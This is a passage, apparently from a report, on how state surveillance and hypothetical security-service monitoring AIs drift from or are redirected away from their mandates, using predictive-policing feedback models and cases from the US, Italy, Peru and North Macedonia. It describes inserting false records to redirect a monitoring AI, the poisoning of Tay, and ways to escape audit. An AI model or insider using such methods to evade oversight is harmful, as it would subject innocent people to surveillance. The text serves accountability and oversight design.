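Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no change to the prediction program. Police who spend 90 per cent of their time in one area and 10 per cent in another would discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10 per cent of those they discover in the second. A service can get the same effect without discarding anything by dividing each finding by the probability that it would look in that area.

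In the 60 and 40 example, 600 of every 1,000 looks go to A and 400 go to B. If 10 per cent of looks in each group produce a finding, A has 60 new findings and B has 40. Dividing these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives the correct result of 100 for each group. Adding them to the archive brings the totals to 160 for A and 140 for B, so A's share falls from 60 to 53 per cent. The old skew continues to fade as corrected findings accumulate. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs in this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio, though with a lot of noise.

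But the service has to look at everyone sometimes, because if it never looks at B, it gets no findings that could correct its view of B. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied this problem in insurance, where companies usually investigate the claims that their model ranks highest. In 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations each, this practice selected the same kind of claim every time and led to wrong estimates of what predicts fraud. When they instead chose claims at random, with higher-ranked claims more likely to be chosen, the estimates converged on the right values. They leave a general proof to later work and have not tested the method on real claims.

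A random check costs an insurer money and annoys a customer, but a security service making one would be reading the messages of someone it has no reason to suspect, which its mandate may forbid. The service could limit random checks to material it already holds lawfully and that analysts are allowed to read, but it would then learn nothing about anyone who does not appear in that material.

Rare checks also produce unstable estimates, because a single finding on an item that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being checked counts as a thousand findings. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-screening system in commercial use that weights its audited items in this way and caps the extreme weights. The cap makes the estimate more stable but reintroduces some of the original bias. The system also has to log each item's chance of a check at the time, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it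 later.

Weighting cannot correct unfair findings. If analysts treat the same ambiguous call as sinister in one group and harmless in the other, the weighted figures will still reflect that difference in treatment. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries no longer reflect the true rates. Reports from the public can also mislead. Semsar and colleagues describe Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of Bogotá, in which districts where victims seldom reported crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

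Rebalancing the training data by group is a cruder correction. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) replaced 30 per cent of Baltimore's training records with synthetic ones drawn equally from each racial group. Before the change, simulated patrols detected 3.4 per cent of crimes in Black areas and 6.7 per cent in White areas. Afterwards, they detected 4.9 per cent in Black areas and 1.6 per cent in White areas, which reversed the gap. The result covers one month with one random seed and could be partly chance, but it is a good reason to test a correction before relying on it.

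### Changes that pass for maintenance

The hypothetical service's assistant gives every call a score from 0 to 100, and analysts read everything above 90. During a security alert a manager lowers the threshold to 80, and the number of people under review rises from 2,000 to 9,000. The alert ends, but nobody resets the threshold. Later an engineer tidying the assistant's written instructions changes "contacts with foreign intelligence officers" to "contacts with foreign officials". The new wording also covers diplomats, trade delegates and the journalists who phone them. In the spring the supplier delivers a new version of the model, which ranks the same files in a different order.

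A monitoring system can move away from its mandate through changes that the service's IT department would probably log as a setting, a wording edit and an upgrade. The service's lawyers might never see these changes, although together they alter whom the state watches and why. An FBI filter tool, for example, left queries uncounted, which had legal consequences. The risk grows when agencies replace models more quickly, and American agencies are now under orders to get new models to their staff quickly.

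The choice of input data can matter as much as the model. When Semsar and colleagues gave PredPol's method only records of aggravated assault, its predictions shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. In a security service, someone might make an equivalent change by ticking a box to add a data source.

Sometimes the change happens in another system. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches, predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac note that many blame changes elsewhere in Google's software, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. A monitoring AI that draws on a phone company's records or another agency's watch list could go wrong in the same way.

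Slow changes may also be harder to handle than sudden ones. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) tested a method that uses a limited number of checks to decide when to switch between models. When the checks were concentrated on priority cases, 3.15 per cent of batches were harmful after an abrupt change in the data and 4.62 per cent during a gradual one. The difference is modest and comes from benchmark data, but it is relevant here because drift in a security service is usually gradual.

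### Redirection by someone with access

A person who wants to redirect a monitoring AI can use any of these mechanisms. They need edit access, whether granted or stolen, to its target list, training records, threshold or instructions. They make the change, give an ordinary reason for it and leave the system running.

Once a system has begun to move away from its mandate, a feedback loop can cause most of the further drift. In the earlier archive of 60 and 40 records, all attention goes to the group with more records. If someone inserts 21 false records for B, the count becomes 60 to 61 and all attention moves to B. After 100 further findings, B has 161 records, of which 140 are genuine. An inspector who checked a handful of them might find nothing wrong. Under the proportional rule, the same 21 records would only raise B's share of attention from 40 to about 50 per cent.

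Adding crime records seems to shift a model's estimates more easily than removing records does. Semsar and colleagues describe a study in which Brantingham altered crime counts by 2 to 20 per cent. Inflating the counts by 10 per cent was enough to shift the model's estimates noticeably, whereas deletions had to be larger to have that effect.

Outsiders can sometimes move an AI system away from its purpose without access to its software. In 2016 users of the message board 4chan flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive messages, which became part of its training data, and the company suspended its account within a day. The change was obvious because Tay's output was public, but a similar change in a monitoring AI would be harder to notice because its rankings are secret.

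Unintended drift and deliberate redirection can produce the same archive, so an inspector who looks only at the rankings can't tell which occurred. The history of the change is more likely to show the difference. Drift usually leaves a long trail of small requests, made under real names for honest if careless reasons, and its effects tend to match what was convenient. Redirection is more likely to leave a sudden break, such as an edit outside the normal procedure, a stated reason that doesn't fit, a gap in the audit log or a result that favours one person. Neither pattern is proof, because careless engineers also leave gaps and a patient insider can work in small steps.

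Drift can also begin innocently and continue deliberately, as when a director learns that the software has drifted towards monitoring her critics and leaves it alone. Her decision not to correct it may leave no trace in the system's records, in which case evidence of what she knew would have to come from emails, minutes or witnesses.

### What a model can establish

A model such as the urn can prove that a rule produces a skew even when everyone follows it honestly. It can also show which features matter, such as whether attention is proportional to past records or goes entirely to the target with the most, and it can be used to test a correction with little effort before anyone relies on it. For a monitoring AI, these results shift some of the burden of proof onto a service that ranks people by its own past findings, which should be able to explain why its feedback loop is harmless.

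The models can't estimate how many services have drifted or how far. They need underlying rates of offending as inputs, and while Lum and Isaac could take theirs from a health survey, no comparable survey exists for spying. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's crime database as complete, which they say is untrue, and left out any deterrent effect of patrols. Real analysts may also weaken the feedback loop by losing interest in a group that never yields anything and looking elsewhere, or strengthen it by reading more into the group's calls because the software has flagged them.

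These models also leave out motive. They treat the person who sets the rule as fixed and indifferent, but a head of service or a minister may have reasons to prefer one error over another. Evidence about those reasons has to come from cases in which investigators obtained the files and questioned the people involved.

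## American intelligence abuses before 1976 and how they came to light

In 1975 and early 1976 the Church Committee, a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho, read internal files of the FBI, the CIA and the NSA and questioned the people who had run their secret programmes. Its main account of domestic spying is *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Many of the programmes it describes started with a limited aim, such as catching foreign spies, and expanded to include people who had broken no law.

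None of these abuses involved AI, though the CIA and the NSA used computers to index people and pick out messages. But the files often show who asked for a change and what reason they gave.

### COINTELPRO and CHAOS

The FBI ran COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", from 1956 to 1971. Counterintelligence normally means stopping foreign spies, but this programme aimed to disrupt political groups inside the United States. According to the Church Committee, it arose partly from frustration with Supreme Court rulings that had limited what the government could do openly against dissidents.

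The programme's first target was the Communist Party. The FBI added the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and the New Left, a broad label for student and anti-war groups, in 1968, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, personally ordered the campaign against the New Left, according to the legal publisher HeinOnline (2026). The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists maintaining "the existing social and political order" among the programme's purposes, along with protecting national security and preventing violence.

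FBI agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informants, which exposed them to attack. From late 1963 the FBI also tried to destroy Martin Luther King's standing as a civil rights leader. By early 1968 headquarters was justifying this by saying that he might one day abandon non-violence.

An FBI investigation could be very hard to close once it had been opened. One field office concluded that an adviser to King did not sympathise with communism. Headquarters told it to carry on, because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist either. By that reasoning, finding nothing was grounds to keep investigating. By 1975 FBI headquarters had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Congress's auditors estimated that only 1.3 per cent of some 17,500 investigations of individuals in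 1974 led to a conviction. The FBI objected that this figure was unfair because it left out investigations of groups.

The CIA's founding statute bars it from law enforcement. According to the Church Committee, the agency nevertheless began Operation CHAOS in 1967, under White House pressure, to collect information on foreign links to American protest. The focus on foreign links kept the work nominally within the CIA's field, but the links could be thin. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* quotes the CIA's description of the activists it wanted the NSA to watch for, which counted living abroad, travelling abroad or attending an international conference as enough of a foreign connection. The CIA was using foreign travel as a poor proxy for foreign control. By 1973 a CIA computer system had indexed some 300,000 people, and the agency had separate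 files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups.

### SHAMROCK and the change to magnetic tape

During the Second World War, military censors had access to all international telegrams. In August 1945 the army wanted to keep reading those of foreign governments, so it sent two representatives to the telegraph companies in New York. An official at one of the companies, ITT, refused. The representatives went back and suggested to a vice-president that ITT wouldn't want to be the only company that failed to cooperate, and he reconsidered. The companies' lawyers advised against taking part, but the executives were willing to ignore this advice if the Attorney General would protect the companies from the consequences.

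This became Operation SHAMROCK, which the NSA inherited in 1952. In 1947 Defence Secretary James Forrestal had assured two of the companies that President Truman approved, and Forrestal's successor renewed the assurance in 1949. The Church Committee found no sign that the companies ever asked for assurance again. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, testified that to the best of his knowledge no president after Truman knew about the operation.

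The programme originally targeted the enciphered telegrams of certain foreign governments. For almost twenty years, the volume of paper tape and microfilm probably protected everyone else, because nobody could have sorted it all by content. Then the companies began to store their messages on magnetic tape. By 1964 the NSA could electronically sort the traffic of one company, RCA Global, using selection lists that included American names. In the programme's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

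Nobody renegotiated the arrangement when the tapes changed. The companies believed the NSA extracted only foreign traffic, and they never asked what it did with the rest. In 1968 an executive at Western Union International, the third company, discovered a microfilm machine in the transmission room. The NSA's courier told the company he came from the Defence Department and didn't know what the machine was for. A service that runs a language model over an old archive makes a similar change, since the data and the paperwork stay the same while the searches become far more powerful.

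### One watch list, 1962 to 1973

The NSA mostly works for other agencies. In the 1960s, they sent it lists of names and words, and its staff searched intercepted messages for these and sent back reports. The basic procedure lasted for more than a decade, but the reasons for listing Americans kept changing.

In May 1962 the FBI wanted to know which American firms and travellers had dealings with Cuba, and it proposed to send the NSA a list of people in whom it had "an investigative or an intelligence interest". Around the same time, the Secret Service began to give the NSA the names of the people it protected, so that the NSA could spot threats to them. Such requests were infrequent, and few people would have objected to those from the Secret Service.

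In October 1967 the head of army intelligence, General William Yarborough, asked the NSA for any sign that foreign governments were controlling American peace and "Black Power" groups. The NSA's director accepted the request the next day, though a senior official at the agency later called it unprecedented. The Secret Service then stretched its purpose by giving the NSA the names of about 180 people and groups from the anti-war and civil rights movements. It did not consider them a direct threat to anyone, but thought demonstrations they joined might endanger officials. The FBI supplied about 950 of the roughly 1,200 American names that had appeared on the NSA's protest list by 1973.

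The NSA gave the project a charter in July 1969 and the codename MINARET. The charter covered foreign attempts to influence American groups, as well as Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", with or without a foreign connection. The suspicion of foreign influence behind Yarborough's request was therefore no longer required. The NSA also stopped accepting names by telephone, which made the procedure more orderly, but each agency still decided whether its own names belonged on the list.

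The NSA's monitoring extended to drug cases in 1970. The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs believed dealers were calling South America from a phone booth in New York's Grand Central Station. It decided it could not legally tap public telephones, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits that carried the calls. Those circuits also carried calls from cities across the country. The bureau eventually submitted 450 American names for a separate drug list, and the NSA classed the work as foreign intelligence because the drugs came from abroad.

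In late 1972 the NSA asked the CIA to do some of the listening because the NSA's own station was staffed by young military operators on short tours of duty, and the NSA didn't want to give them a list of American names. If software had done the listening, the NSA would not have needed people it could trust with the names.

At their height in early 1973, the watch lists held 600 American and 6,000 foreign names. *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens* (Burr, 2017) reports that they included the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy, the actor Donald Sutherland and the group Vietnam Veterans Against the War. The NSA might pick up any message to, from or about someone on the lists, so it could also collect other people's communications. Its analysts read a magazine correspondent's report from Southeast Asia and a message that mentioned a senator's wife.

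The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports from the lists between 1969 and 1973. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters or control over them, and an FBI official testified that the bureau got very little of use. General Lew Allen, who became the NSA's director in August 1973, defended the work at a public hearing. He said the government had prevented a major terrorist act and kept out some large drug shipments.

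### The Huston Plan

In 1970 President Nixon's White House tried to use several agencies together against protesters. Tom Charles Huston, a presidential aide, coordinated a plan that recommended opening mail and breaking into buildings, and described both as illegal. It also proposed rewriting the NSA's secret directives so that the agency could target channels carrying Americans' messages. Huston later testified that nobody had objected to the mail opening or the burglaries on legal or constitutional grounds. Nixon approved the plan but withdrew his approval five days later, after Hoover objected.

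The withdrawal had little effect on what the agencies were already doing. The heads of the FBI and the CIA had signed a document telling Nixon that mail opening had stopped, but the CIA was still opening letters and passing the results to the FBI. The two agencies had asked Nixon to permit mail opening while it was already going on, and it continued after he said no.

The watch list also continued, in this case with the White House's knowledge. In January 1971 the NSA's director, Noel Gayler, met the defence secretary and the Attorney General to discuss how the NSA could help with "domestic problems", and wrote down ground rules. His memorandum served a new interagency committee that had grown out of the Huston Plan. An inspector who looked only at formal presidential orders would have concluded that the plan was dead.

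Huston himself came to see the danger. He told the senators that officials could mistake political considerations for national security. They might then move from targeting a young man with a bomb to one with a picket sign, and then to someone with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

### How the programmes came to light

The FBI's COINTELPRO programme came to light through a burglary. On 8 March 1971, activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, took its files and mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. One document contained the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". Hoover formally ended the programme the following month, and a television reporter later sued the government to find out what the word meant.

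The *New York Times* revealed the CIA's domestic spying on 22 December 1974. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up the Church Committee, according to Today in Civil Liberties History.

A criminal case had already ended MINARET by then, although the public didn't know it. In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Keith* that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic organisations, even for national security. Courts were also starting to make prosecutors disclose electronic surveillance of defendants. In 1973 officials preparing for one trial discovered that the NSA had intercepted some of the defendants' messages. The head of the Justice Department's criminal division, Henry Petersen, had never heard of the watch list. The government dropped the prosecution rather than explain the list in court.

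Petersen then asked the FBI about its part in the list. The bureau replied that this was not really electronic surveillance, because the NSA didn't know whose messages it would pick up. The FBI had more than 600 names on the list at the time. On 1 October 1973 the Attorney General told the NSA to stop passing such material to the FBI and the Secret Service. The NSA closed the list that autumn.

SHAMROCK took the longest to uncover. L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer on the committee's staff, was one of two people assigned to investigate the NSA, as he recalls in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999). The lead came in May 1975, in papers from the Rockefeller Commission, President Ford's inquiry into the CIA, which mentioned that the CIA had provided cover for an NSA office in New York that copied telegrams. When the committee's staff asked about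 this in June, the NSA would not confirm it. In July it offered to tell only Church and his vice-chairman, and it gave the first detailed account in September, after newspapers had printed parts of the story. In March 1976, months after Church had read his findings into the public record, the NSA reported that a lower-level employee had been keeping another file on the programme.

The Rockefeller Commission had examined the CIA's listening for drug dealers and found no evidence that the agency had directly targeted Americans. The senators obtained a CIA memorandum from November 1972 that the commission had missed. It contradicted the commission's finding because it recorded that the NSA had supplied the "sensitive" names.

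### Why routine supervision found so little

The NSA made MINARET hard to find. It left serial numbers and its own name off the reports and kept them out of its ordinary files. It also asked some recipients to destroy the material or return it within two weeks, a precaution it didn't take even with its most sensitive legitimate intelligence. In modern terms, the searches that most needed an audit log had none. An inspector who sampled the NSA's ordinary files would probably have found nothing wrong.

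There was also little law to judge the work against. The NSA had no statutory charter, only secret directives, and its general counsel said that no existing statute limited its signals intelligence. Its mission under the directives was to collect foreign intelligence, a term that expanded to cover whatever policymakers wanted to know. The interagency board that set the NSA's priorities was told of Yarborough's request but never discussed the inclusion of American names. NSA officials argued that the board had in effect approved the practice, because its own members submitted the names.

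At least two Attorneys General and two defence secretaries appear to have known in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans, but did nothing. When the committee questioned three of these four, none recalled the watch list. Gayler said that he had learned of it about ten months after he became director, but one of his senior officials testified that Gayler had reviewed every piece of it.

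Congress seldom asked what the intelligence agencies were doing. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* quotes Church as saying of an earlier oversight arrangement that "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog". Two committee chairmen did hear about the telegram arrangement in 1948, when Forrestal's office asked Congress to legalise it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill in a closed session. Forrestal's representative then told its chairman that the department did not want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further.

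Targets who suspected the government was watching them had trouble getting anyone to believe them. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the Church Committee, said some of his family had told him for years what the FBI was doing. He had assured them they were wrong.

The agencies' staff rarely objected on legal grounds. COINTELPRO depended on many agents, and informants took part in 83 per cent of a sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases. Yet William Sullivan, who ran the bureau's intelligence division for ten years, said he never heard anyone ask whether their work was lawful. Objections had more effect when they came from someone whose job was to consider the law. In January 1973 the CIA's general counsel advised that the drug intercepts might be illegal, and the CIA stopped making them. The NSA, which had no charter that the intercepts could violate, continued for several more months.

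### Rogue elephant or obedient servant

In 1975, while investigating plots to assassinate foreign leaders, Church suggested that the CIA might have behaved like a "rogue elephant". The House of Representatives held its own inquiry under Otis Pike, a New York congressman. Its findings, later printed as the House Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1976), were instead that the CIA had been highly responsive to the president and his national security adviser. Both views were mainly about operations abroad, so neither shows who controlled the spying at home.

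CHAOS and MINARET mostly fit the pattern of a government misusing its intelligence services. White House pressure was behind both CHAOS and the army unit that made the 1967 request. In his prepared statement, Allen (1975) described the watch list as a response to "external requirements". That was accurate, but it shifted responsibility to other agencies and left out the 50 to 75 names that the NSA had added itself.

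COINTELPRO is closer to an escape from government control, since Hoover directed it and used it against people whom no court would have convicted. But he was useful to the people who should have supervised him, and a president who accepts favours from a service is in a weak position to discipline it. According to the Church Committee, every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's permitted, and some encouraged, agencies to handle essentially political intelligence. Lyndon Johnson, for example, asked the FBI to run checks on the staff of his 1964 election opponent.

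SHAMROCK began as government policy, but the government later lost track of it, largely because people stopped asking about it. The mail opening more clearly escaped government control, because the agencies misled the president about it.

It can be hard to tell whether a security service is following its political masters or leading them, because the service also influences what they fear. The FBI's analysts at first judged communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement an "obvious failure". Hoover later told Congress that the influence was "vitally important", although the facts had not significantly changed. By contrast, the FBI's reports on protests against the Vietnam War stressed communist involvement, which matched what President Johnson already believed. A police chief in New Haven found that rumours his own officers had dismissed had reached the president in FBI reports,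 which made them look like signs of an impending catastrophe.

### The reforms and the limits of one country's record

The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally required a court order for electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The act also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to issue those orders in secret. Decades later, that court dealt with the FBI's uncounted queries. The Church Committee had pointed out that only an administrative decision had ended the watch list, so a president could have ordered the NSA to restart it. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) describes surveillance of citizens as changing from a routine practice to an exception that the law had to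 permit.

The American files are strong evidence that a service can exceed its mandate through small, mostly sincere requests, and that a single programme can both serve a president and mislead him, but they can't show how often this happens. The investigation followed the Watergate scandal, when the president was weak, his opponents controlled Congress and the press had sources inside the agencies. Services in Italy, Peru, North Macedonia and South Korea have faced different kinds of scrutiny, and their cases may not follow the same pattern.

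Even in the United States, the figures are incomplete. The NSA had destroyed its watch-list reports from before the autumn of 1969, and it destroyed all its drug files within months of ending that work. In its official history, the agency later confused the watch list with a separate set of biographical files on 73,000 Americans, as Burr points out. Investigators know only about the programmes that a burglar, a reporter, a defendant or a committee lawyer happened to come across. MINARET ended quietly in 1973, and the public might never have heard of it without the inquiry two years later.

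## Security services outside democratic control in Italy, Peru, North Macedonia and South Korea

The Church Committee could read the agencies' own files. In Italy, Peru, North Macedonia and South Korea, journalists, opposition politicians or insiders had to produce evidence before the courts and parliaments could do much. The records are therefore less complete, but unlike the American files, they describe an intelligence chief who came close to running his country.

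### Italy: an old list and a new plan

SIFAR, Italy's military secret service, kept three lists of people it distrusted. List E, begun in 1952, was meant for people shown by concrete evidence to be capable of sabotage or guerrilla attacks. According to *Il Piano Solo e la teoria del golpe negli anni Sessanta* (Manca, Mantica and Fragalà, 2000), official inquiries later established that the list held 731 names and that the service last updated it in 1957. Manca, Mantica and Fragalà were members of a parliamentary commission on terrorism, but in this text they argued for their own position.

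General Giovanni De Lorenzo, who ran SIFAR from 1956 to 1962, went much further. The service began opening files on people across public life in about 1959 and eventually held more than 157,000, according to l'Unità (1991), the Communist Party's newspaper. The paper was not neutral, because Communist leaders were on list E, so its figure is less reliable than the 731. Unlike list E, the general files seem to have had no test for including someone.

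By 1964 De Lorenzo commanded the Carabinieri, a police force that is part of the armed forces. He had left trusted men in SIFAR, and Giorgio Manes, a general who investigated the affair, reported that De Lorenzo could still make use of the service. De Lorenzo therefore had a good deal of control over SIFAR without holding a post in it, and its organisation chart would not have shown this.

That June the government of Aldo Moro lost a vote in parliament and resigned. President Antonio Segni feared a repeat of the unrest of July 1960 and pressed for an emergency plan. The Carabinieri's three divisions drafted one, known as Piano Solo. The force would have carried it out alone, without the ordinary police, seizing the people the authorities considered most dangerous and holding them somewhere isolated.

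SIFAR had sent list E to the Carabinieri's divisions in April. In June and July the force's headquarters also sent copies to local commands and police headquarters. The stated purpose was to update the personal details, since some of the people on the list had died. But the copies also gave names collected in the early 1950s to officers who might have had to make arrests in a political crisis, without anyone needing to add a name. A surviving fragment of the list has 44 entries, nine of them for members of parliament.

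Italians still disagree about whether this was preparation for a coup. Manca and colleagues think it was not. The plan consisted of three drafts on squared paper, one typed, one in pen and one in pencil, and the interior ministry already had a workable plan of the same kind, dating from 1961. Francesco Cossiga, who later took custody of the drafts for the government, testified that no list of names was attached. But l'Unità (1991) reported that members of the parliamentary commission who read the full text considered the plan aggressive and militarily faultless.

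Giulio Andreotti, defence minister in 1964, testified that he had never seen the plan and that it had no real importance. Manca and colleagues cite this as a sign that it was harmless. But his testimony may be more important for the question of democratic control, because it suggests that a force under his ministry could outline the detention of citizens during a government crisis without the minister reading the plan.

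The politicians themselves checked on De Lorenzo by asking one another about him. In December 1965, the cabinet was about to make him chief of staff of the army. The deputy prime minister, Pietro Nenni, had heard the rumours about 1964, so he asked the prime minister, the interior minister and Andreotti whether the general was loyal. All three vouched for him, but at least one of them had not seen the main document.

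Magazines made the affair public in the spring of 1967. The Commissione stragi's *Relazione semestrale sullo stato dei lavori* (1991), a progress report by the same parliamentary commission, gives the dates of the official inquiries. A panel under General Beolchini had been investigating SIFAR's misconduct since January 1967. In May, after the weekly *L'Espresso* published its revelations about the plan, the authorities told Manes to identify the magazine's sources. They did not set up an inquiry into the plan itself until January 1968.

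Two months later, a court in Rome convicted the *L'Espresso* journalists Eugenio Scalfari and Lino Jannuzzi in a case that De Lorenzo had brought. The judges held that none of their claims had any basis in truth. But in 1968 the government was keeping parts of the inquiries' papers secret, and parliament received the full versions only on 28 December 1990. According to a Camera dei deputati document, governments invoked state secrecy heavily in the SIFAR affair and fairly rarely afterwards.

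Manca and colleagues cite a KGB officer, Leonid Kolosov, who claimed to have compiled the dossier behind the *L'Espresso* articles from papers supplied by Carabinieri officers hostile to De Lorenzo. If he was telling the truth, a foreign service helped to expose an Italian one for its own purposes. That would be a reason to check the documents more carefully, though not evidence enough to call them false.

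List E ended in 1968, and a law of 1977 split the secret services into a military and a civilian branch. According to l'Unità, one of De Lorenzo's men took some files that the state should have destroyed and gave them to Licio Gelli, head of the secret masonic lodge P2. List E has vanished, although copies had gone to two ministries, the Carabinieri's commands and every police headquarters.

The 1977 reform also gave parliament an oversight committee, the Comitato parlamentare per i servizi di informazione e sicurezza, but its powers soon proved narrow. Its *Relazione sulla raccolta e conservazione delle informazioni riservate* (1997) describes how the committee tried to see a file that the civilian service, SISDE, had built up between 1991 and 1993 from a source called "Achille". The file covered factions in the ruling Christian Democratic party, appointments at the state broadcaster, the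 Pope's health and the Milan prosecutors investigating political corruption.

SISDE's director at first denied in writing that the file existed. When the committee found out that it did, the government said it could show the file but had no duty to. It agreed in November 1996, after at least a year of requests. The committee's members then found blank pages marked as sent to prosecutors in Brescia, but the chief prosecutor there replied that he had received only copies, so the originals should still have been in the folder. The committee discovered this only because it checked the service's explanation with someone outside the service.

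### Peru: what Montesinos paid for each check

In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, an adviser to President Alberto Fujimori, was in practice the head of Peru's intelligence service, the SIN. He tapped the phones of enemies and allies. Twenty-five screens on his office wall showed pictures from hidden cameras in places such as the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. His staff also transcribed television news around the clock and added up the airtime given to each side.

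The SIN's budget was secret, Congress did not supervise it, and it grew at least fiftyfold during the 1990s. By 2000 it was about $1.5 million a month, of which Montesinos could spend roughly $1.1 million without accounting for it to anyone. These figures come from *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004), which reconstructed his bribes from receipts, contracts and videotapes.

Montesinos made the tapes himself, filming people as they took his cash so that none of them could denounce him without incriminating themselves. The recordings also protected him from Fujimori, who could not dismiss a man able to ruin him. This was a form of the guardianship dilemma in which the protector's power over the president came from recordings rather than an army.

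The bribes date from 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori a third term.

| Who he paid | Typical bribe per month | How many he needed | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Ten more votes in a Congress of 120 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | Three of five Supreme Court judges, and some in lower courts | About $250,000, partly a guess |
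| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million under the known monthly contracts | Every widely watched channel | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is the least reliable of these figures. McMillan and Zoido could trace only about $100,000 a month and assumed the rest for 26 judges whose payments they had no data on. The often-quoted ratio of a hundred to one between payments to a television owner and to a politician fits the largest channel, Channel 4, which got $1.5 million a month, while a typical politician got perhaps $15,000. Channel 2 got $500,000, about 33 times as much as the politician.

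In return for that money, Channel 2 signed a contract that gave Montesinos control of its news. He reviewed each day's programmes before they aired, and the channel could broadcast nothing political without his written approval.

Montesinos could bribe individual politicians cheaply because he did not need any particular one. Fujimori's party had 51 seats and needed 61 for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 members of other parties to defect, two more than necessary, so none of them could demand more money by threatening to leave. He paid another five to stay in their own parties and inform on them. The owners of the large television channels could each demand a high price, because a single channel he had not bought could still have exposed him.

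McMillan and Zoido also think that the government had more to lose from television. A government that breaks the constitution has most to fear from many citizens acting together, but each will hesitate unless they expect others to join in. People who see an abuse reported on television learn about it and also know that many others have heard, whereas a judge's ruling that no newspaper reports gives them neither kind of knowledge.

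They put the argument in a small formula. Let V(M, J) be the value to Montesinos of his control, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judiciary. They propose that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

Controlling the judges helped Montesinos only if he also controlled television. McMillan and Zoido therefore conclude that the news media were the strongest check on Peru's government.

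The prices only partly support this, because they measure what a seller could demand. Television owners were richer than judges, and Fujimori had already weakened the judges. By 1997, 73 per cent of judges held provisional posts, from which the government could remove them. Judges with secure posts might have demanded much more.

The case of Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, suggests that influence over the courts was worth more than it cost. In 1997 his channel reported on torture within the SIN and on Montesinos's income. Ivcher later said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over his news. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, without which he could not legally own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders. Surviving receipts show payments of only $3,000 to $5,000 to judges connected with the case.

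Bribe prices also leave out people who couldn't be bought. *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper whose owners valued its reputation, took no money, and neither did its small cable station, Channel N. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a tape at a press conference that showed Montesinos paying a politician $15,000 to change parties. Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly until the channels that had taken bribes showed it too. The government collapsed, Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan, and Venezuelan authorities arrested Montesinos.

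More than 1,400 people faced charges over their part in the network. The secret would have come out almost immediately if each of them had been as likely to talk as the independent staff in the earlier example of the march. But people who have been filmed taking a bribe do not decide independently whether to talk, so a large staff is a safeguard only while most of its members have nothing to hide. Many of those charged were later convicted using the same records that had kept them quiet.

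Peru's courts took longer to recover than its presidency. Fujimori's successor, Alejandro Toledo, said in 2004 that he could not remove corrupt judges because the law now required him to respect their independence.

### North Macedonia: interception without the phone company

On 9 February 2015 Zoran Zaev, the opposition leader in what was then called Macedonia, began releasing recordings of illegally intercepted calls in batches. In many of them, ministers and officials discussed government business. The prime minister, Nikola Gruevski, blamed foreign spies. Suspicion fell on the domestic security service, the UBK, whose director was Gruevski's cousin.

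According to the civil-society network BCSDN, the European Commission recruited independent legal experts, led by former Commission official Reinhard Priebe, to examine what the recordings had revealed. The group's most important technical finding was that the service had direct access to the phone operators' networks.

In the more usual arrangement, a judge signs an order for one number and the service takes it to the phone company, where an employee checks the order and starts copying that number's traffic to the service. The company keeps its own record of the numbers it has tapped, which an inspector can compare with the court's orders. To listen to a number without an order, the service would have to forge one or persuade an employee to ignore the lack of one.

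With direct access, the company provides a permanent connection and the service chooses which numbers to tap. If the judge still signs 300 orders but the service taps a 301st number, any record would be in the service's own system, where the company can't see it or report it. Nobody at the company receives a request they could refuse, as the ITT official refused the army's in 1945. The law still requires an order, but only the service can tell whether it is complying.

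A monitoring AI connected directly to such a feed would have the same weakness. Its audit log might be complete and accurate, but an inspector would have nothing independent to compare it with. It would help if the phone company, or a separate agency that controls the switch, kept a second record. North Macedonia later took the second approach, placing a new technical agency between the operators and the services. That works only as long as the same people don't gain influence over the new agency.

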